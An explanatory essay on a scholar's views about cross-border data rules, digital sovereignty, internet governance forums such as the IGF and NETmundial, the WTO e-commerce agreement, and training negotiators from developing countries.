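The economic case for open data flows is strong for poor countries too. A small exporter in Kenya may depend on foreign services for its website, payments and accounts. If the government requires those services to store data locally, they may raise their prices or withdraw, and local alternatives may be worse. Few foreign AI companies would build a data centre just to serve a small market.

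In 2025, economists at the OECD and the WTO modelled the effects of data rules. They estimated that global output and exports would fall most if every country closed its borders to data. Both would also fall if countries abolished their data rules, because people would trust online services less. Combining open data flows with safeguards gave the best result.

These estimates are evidence against broad localisation as a route to development, but they are compatible with much of Maciel's advice. She accepts that restrictions can drive companies out of small markets and says any exceptions should be targeted. The estimates are harder to reconcile with Nigeria's proposal, which set no limit on the restrictions a government could choose. Global averages also do not show who gains. A country could benefit from cheaper foreign services today and still fail to develop its own companies, which is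 the outcome that worries her.

### Security and digital sovereignty

Governments increasingly restrict data and technology for reasons of national security, a trend Maciel studied in her doctoral thesis. Political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a security threat and so justify measures that would otherwise be hard to defend. The title of Maciel-Hibbard (2018), in *Protection des données personnelles et cyber(in)sécurité*, indicates that she had already connected personal data with security as a doctoral student.

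This background helps explain why Maciel, in her March presentation, advised developing countries to bring development into debates about economic security. She also advised them to diversify their partners. When the United States limits exports of advanced chips to weaken China, other countries may lose access too. At the later Rio panel, she went through the layers of an AI system, from hardware and computing capacity to models, the interfaces through which programs use them, and language and content. According to Data Privacy Brasil, she argued that export controls and similar measures affect each layer differently and make it harder for developing countries to take part in the AI industry.

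Many governments have responded by claiming digital sovereignty, meaning control over the data, infrastructure and technology they depend on. Maciel addressed the subject at Brazil's Internet Forum in May 2025, where she spoke about the role of the state and of collaboration with other groups in managing cloud infrastructure, according to Digital Watch. At the Rio panel, she said that having data centres in Brazil can make it easier to enforce Brazilian law and can support the digital economy, but cannot by itself deliver sovereignty, development or economic security.

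She gave two reasons. The first is that under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. An American court may therefore be able to obtain data from a data centre near São Paulo if an American company runs it. The second is that developing algorithms and platforms generates more value than processing data, so a country can host many data centres and still earn little from AI.

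Maciel wants an industrial policy that distinguishes between foreign and domestic data centres, and between public and private ones. She would combine it with stronger competition law, including Brazil's bill on digital markets. These measures would address the ownership problem better than a simple localisation rule, but a Brazilian-owned data centre would still need imported chips and might run foreign models. Very few countries could control every layer of the AI supply chain, and export controls make this harder.

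Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, questioned the goal itself on the same panel. She argued that many state projects in the name of sovereignty leave countries dependent on foreign technology and weaken data protection, and that large data centres damage the places where they are built. She believes sovereignty should include communities' freedom to decide whether to adopt AI at all. Maciel's approach assumes that a country benefits from a larger share of the digital economy, which Venturini considers unproven.

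Maciel claims less for trade policy than for industrial policy. In the March presentation, she says that trade rules alone will not correct the inequalities of the data economy, though they can either lock countries into a marginal position or leave them able to escape it.

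## Where does she think digital rules should be made, and who should take part?

Before she turned to trade, Maciel spent several years in multistakeholder governance bodies, where companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. Trade negotiators usually meet without those groups. Her views on where governments should make digital rules draw on both approaches, and she criticises both.

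### Her experience in three bodies

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual United Nations meeting that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Anyone can take part, and the forum makes no binding decisions. Some governments wanted more from it, so the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up a working group on improving it. Digital Watch lists Maciel as a member in 2011 and 2012. In its 2012 report, the group recommended that each meeting address specific policy questions and record where participants agreed and disagreed. It also called for steadier funding and more participants from developing countries, but did not propose giving the forum any decision-making power.

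NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo in April 2014, came out of a political crisis. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. Llansó and Shears (2014), in *Beyond NETmundial*, write that his disclosures emboldened governments that wanted to run the internet among themselves, and made American support for multistakeholder governance look hypocritical. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, was a leading critic of the surveillance. She agreed to host the conference after meeting Fadi Chehadé, then head of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

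The meeting drew 1,480 participants from 97 countries, according to NETmundial (2014), and produced a non-binding statement with principles for internet governance and a roadmap. The United States had announced a month earlier that it planned to give up its oversight of the domain name system, and the statement asked that people outside ICANN have a say in the handover. Llansó and Shears report that the drafters apparently weakened another passage, which had mentioned a structural separation between ICANN and the technical management of domain names. The final version asked only for a discussion of how policy and operations relate.

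Maciel sat on NETmundial's executive committee, one of several mixed committees that the organisers used to put governments and other participants on an equal footing. According to Bachollet (2024), in *EURALO Newsletter Special NetMundial+10 edition*, she said at an anniversary event in 2024 that the aim was to restore trust and counterbalance approaches centred on governments. Chehadé, a fellow organiser, called her "a true shaper of NETmundial" in the event's chat, which ICANN has published, but his compliment doesn't show which parts of the statement she influenced.

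Maciel later co-wrote a case study of the meeting, *The Global Multistakeholder Meeting on the Future of Internet Governance (NETmundial)* (Maciel, Zingales and Fink, 2015). She was also on the research team for *Extracting lessons from NETmundial*, a study by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC). APC recommended mixed organising committees for other processes, and more time for participants to comment on the final text. Neither study is a fully independent evaluation, because Maciel had helped to run the event.

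Two think tanks, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute, launched the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace in 2017 for a narrower purpose, to propose standards of behaviour for states and companies. That November the Commission called on everyone to refrain from intentionally and substantially damaging the "public core" of the internet, by which it meant the systems that route data, the domain names and numbers that identify machines, the cryptography that secures connections, and the physical cables. A government would violate the norm if it corrupted the domain name system so that users in many countries reached false websites, but not if it broke into one ministry's email. The norm is not binding. The commissioners produced it collectively, and Maciel, who was not a commissioner, took part through the Commission's research advisory group.

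### Trade talks and closed clubs

At an online seminar of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) in March 2021, Maciel compared internet governance to a restaurant, according to CGI.br's transcript, *Seminário Internacional de Governança da Internet* (2021). Governments, companies, civil society and engineers sit at one table, the IGF, and agree on a menu of problems. They then send each problem to a specialised body: domain names to ICANN, telecommunications to the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and trade to the WTO.

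Maciel said that by 2021 subjects were moving from the IGF to trade talks, which political scientists call "forum shifting". IGF participants had discussed data flows, spam, cybersecurity and network neutrality for years, and WTO negotiators were now drafting treaty rules on them. Outsiders, including the people who run the networks, could speak only if governments invited them, which had happened to Maciel twice. She overstated slightly when she said that members' proposals were not published anywhere, since the European Union had put its main proposal online in 2019. The joint negotiating text, however, was confidential.

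She held the IGF partly responsible. In her view, it had worked well as a place for debate but had never given rich and poor countries a place to make decisions together, so governments that wanted decisions went elsewhere.

Maciel worried less about the WTO, which has nearly every country as a member, than about smaller groups. A decade earlier, people in her field had argued over whether cybersecurity belonged in the ITU, where governments decide, or in a multistakeholder forum. By 2021 she thought the choice was between forums open to all countries and clubs of rich ones. She mentioned a proposal for ten or twelve "like-minded" countries to form a technology alliance and discuss AI, technical standards and data. Some companies had also just asked the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to create a mechanism for data flows, cybersecurity and AI. Developing countries would join such groups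 only when the founders found it useful.

She applied the same reasoning to China, whose delegates had become very active in setting technical standards at the ITU. She welcomed this because a country that takes part accepts the institution's rules and hears other countries' arguments. She said China was seeking advantages for its own companies, as Western countries had done. She objected to calls for research in which scholars would list the dangers of Chinese participation without first examining whether there were any. Her evidence that participation was making China more open was weak, since she cited only reports from people who follow the debate there.

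Laura DeNardis of American University, the other speaker, said a Chinese proposal at the ITU for a new internet protocol did not solve any problem that needed solving. She also doubted that global forums matter as much as their participants think. She argued that engineers and companies govern the internet through what they design and operate, while everyone else is discussing how to govern it. She still valued the forums as a way to balance the power of governments and companies.

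This is a fair criticism of the restaurant picture, in which problems stay on the menu until someone deals with them, but it applies less to trade agreements. A treaty clause on data limits what a government may do even if it misdescribes how networks operate, so it matters who takes part in the negotiations. Maciel did not think wider participation would be enough. She said no system of governance would be legitimate unless it put the unequal distribution of digital wealth at its centre.

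### The United Nations processes and AI

The UN has since tried to bring more of these subjects back to forums open to every country. In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact sets out non-binding commitments on connectivity, human rights, data and AI, and it called for a global dialogue on AI governance. Gaballa (2024) notes in an Internet Society article, *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, that governments negotiated the compact with limited input from others.

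A second process, WSIS+20, reviewed what had happened since the original summit. Its outcome, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 17 December 2025, made the IGF a permanent UN body, so the forum's mandate no longer needs to be renewed. CGI.br's *Documentos da Cúpula Mundial sobre a Sociedade da Informação +20* (2026), a Portuguese translation, includes a paragraph in which governments acknowledge that many developing countries lack the money, technical means and institutions to take full part in international digital policy.

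Making the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent does not fix the weakness Maciel had identified, which is that it lacks a place to reach decisions. Brazil proposed a working group to clarify the IGF's future role and governance, but governments left the proposal out of the final document, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Road to WSIS+20*. In 2021, Maciel had called an earlier UN proposal for a stronger IGF very good but ten years late.

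In her July 2025 teaching slides, Maciel writes that trade rules "must align with" international initiatives for a people-centred and development-oriented digital society, such as WSIS and the Compact. She does not explain how to achieve this. If a trade agreement conflicts with the Compact, a government risks a legal dispute only by breaking the trade agreement, because the Compact is not binding. Negotiators would therefore have to align the two while drafting the trade agreement, for instance by including an exception for policies that the Compact encourages.

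In a 2021 talk, Maciel was not sure whether AI belonged under internet governance. She said an AI system needs data that may travel over the internet, but does not necessarily need the internet to run. She had seen European organisations move staff and money from privacy and security to AI, which worried her because the older problems had not gone away. The UN later scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, where governments and others can exchange views but have no mandate to write binding rules.

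She advised finding the points where the two fields meet and working on those. Otherwise, she said, internet governance would become like an organism that tries to swallow every digital subject. A separate UN dialogue on AI fits that advice. But the overlap has grown since she spoke, because most people now use AI systems through online services, which raise familiar questions about data transfers, privacy and the power of large platforms.

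### Was the WTO e-commerce deal a victory for multilateralism?

In her 2024 commentary on the draft Agreement on Electronic Commerce, Maciel applies similar tests to the WTO. She calls the text a "negotiating success" and a victory for cooperation at a time of fragmentation, but says it was not a victory for multilateralism. A multilateral WTO agreement is one that the whole membership accepts. The participants in the talks accounted for more than 90% of world trade, but Brazil, Indonesia and the United States did not endorse the result. She describes the United States as the unmatched leader of the digital economy, so its absence was a serious gap.

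India, South Africa and Namibia disputed the legality of such talks and argued that the talks undermine decision-making by consensus. Türkiye joined the critics even though it took part in the e-commerce talks.

WTO treaties allow some members to make agreements among themselves, but every member must consent before such an agreement can become part of WTO law. In July 2024, 125 members, about three-quarters of the membership, failed for the fourth time to add a deal that would make foreign investment easier. Maciel took this as a warning for the e-commerce agreement, and she was right, as its supporters failed twice in 2025 to add it.

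Its defenders can reply that willing countries should be able to move ahead, since an agreement that binds only its signatories takes no rights away from anyone else. Otherwise, a single objector can block it for everyone. Blocking it would not produce a rule for all members either, and governments would keep signing smaller deals, adding to the patchwork that Maciel criticises. She accepts much of this, writing that such initiatives may strengthen the WTO as a place to negotiate and that common basic rules give businesses and consumers more certainty.

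She objects to treating the opponents as merely obstructive. Many developing countries believe that rich members broke the promises of the Doha Round, the trade talks that began in 2001 and whose stated aim was development. Adding new agreements without addressing that complaint may deepen the division. She wanted a diplomatic solution that took everyone's concerns into account and let all sides save face.

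The case for moving ahead is strongest for practical rules, such as those that give electronic signatures legal force, and weaker where the first signatories set terms that others will later have to accept. The draft creates an oversight committee that only parties to the agreement may join. Maciel therefore wants the wider WTO membership, think tanks and academics to examine how the agreement affects development.

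At the ministerial conference in March 2026, the supporters adopted their interim arrangements without waiting for consensus. These will let them apply the agreement among themselves once enough of them have accepted it. The agreement remains outside WTO law, and other members still question its status. Maciel had hoped the supporters would reach a settlement with their critics, but they did not.

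In 2024 she suggested that leaders might first need to discuss disputes over data flows, which had become a security issue, in more political settings such as the G7 and the G20. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier criticism of rich countries' clubs. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, but the G7 has no developing countries. Although leaders' talks are separate from rule-making, a position that the G7 countries agree on in private can easily become the starting point for everyone else.

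### Who prepares the negotiators?

A government gains little from a seat at the WTO if its diplomats can't follow the discussion. Diplo trains diplomats in Geneva because the WTO, the ITU and many national missions are there. In her 2021 talk, Maciel said many of these diplomats knew trade law extremely well but had no idea how the internet works. The internet splits a message into small packets, which may cross several countries on their way. A negotiator who doesn't know this could draft a ban on data leaving the country without realising that even an email between two local offices might break it. She said Diplo's training should give diplomats the knowledge to decide, without steering them towards a particular decision.

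She puts this into practice in her July 2025 slides, which begin in the 1990s with the tension between national laws and a technology that crosses borders. Governments "solved" this tension by removing barriers to goods, capital and technology. She then presents the global internet as the product of common technical protocols, the institutions that followed WSIS, and trade liberalisation. She notes that "digital sovereignty" was a taboo expression in that period. Later slides cover the American model for digital trade rules, the shift of rule-making to Asia and the Pacific, and a newer order in which states put their own security first.

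The slides do reflect a point of view. One includes a question about the setbacks of "Digital governance through digital trade", and another includes the claim that most countries depend on technology and skills from abroad. But students also get evidence for the other side. Trade among CPTPP members grew by 5.5% from 2018 to 2021, and by 13.2% between members that had no earlier trade agreement with each other. These figures cover all trade, not just digital trade, and do not show how much of the growth the agreement caused.

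Maciel has surveyed internet governance courses twice, once worldwide and once in Africa. She found that courses in Africa were available in English and only rarely in French, although many people there speak local languages. She proposed training respected members of a community, who could then teach others in their own language, starting with problems they already face. She also complained that courses covered human rights and infrastructure well but gave little space to economics. She expected the next dispute over who benefits from digital technology to be about how companies extract value from data.

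Diplo has tried using AI for some of this work. In March 2024 it published three versions of a possible Global Digital Compact, describing its method as experimental. Its own AI system generated two of them from notes of a two-day meeting in Geneva, participants' conversations with a chatbot, and background documents. Students wrote the third with AI assistance during a simulated negotiation in 2023. Diplo's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) presents these drafts as the institution's work, so they are not evidence of Maciel's views. A tool like this could save a small delegation time, but it does not settle disagreements. For example, the longer AI draft includes a promise to foster data localisation as long as it does not "unduly restrict" cross-border data flows, but does not define what counts as undue.

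Small delegations also face practical obstacles. In their 2020 paper on the e-commerce talks, Guglya and Maciel write that these delegations need interpretation at meetings, documents translated into all the WTO's official languages, and timetables that small missions can manage. They thought these needs were fairly easy to meet, and organisers had already met some of the requests. Even so, the obstacles affected the negotiations. Developing countries made few proposals, most of them without treaty wording, and no least developed country had made any. Guglya and Maciel also recommended more openness, to help companies and civil society in poorer countries follow the talks. Confidentiality also makes it harder for diplomats to ask engineers at home whether a clause would work, because they cannot share the draft.

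Many governments therefore rely on outside advice, such as the 2020 paper. It grew out of a seminar where officials from developing countries asked for help with the technical issues. The British government paid for the project while taking part in the same negotiations. The fund promised impartial advice, and the paper, which questions several positions of rich countries, shows no sign of interference. But donors can withdraw funding, and Maciel noted in her 2025 slides that development assistance is shrinking.

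In her March 2026 webinar slides, Maciel proposes more independent support. She suggests that developing countries share training resources to help them write alternatives to the standard clauses of the advanced digital economies. She also wants backing for think tanks in the Global South, which could advise trade negotiators on strategy. She does not say who should pay for them. Large developing countries such as Brazil and India could afford to, but they have their own trade interests, so a small country might also need a second opinion on advice from think tanks they fund.
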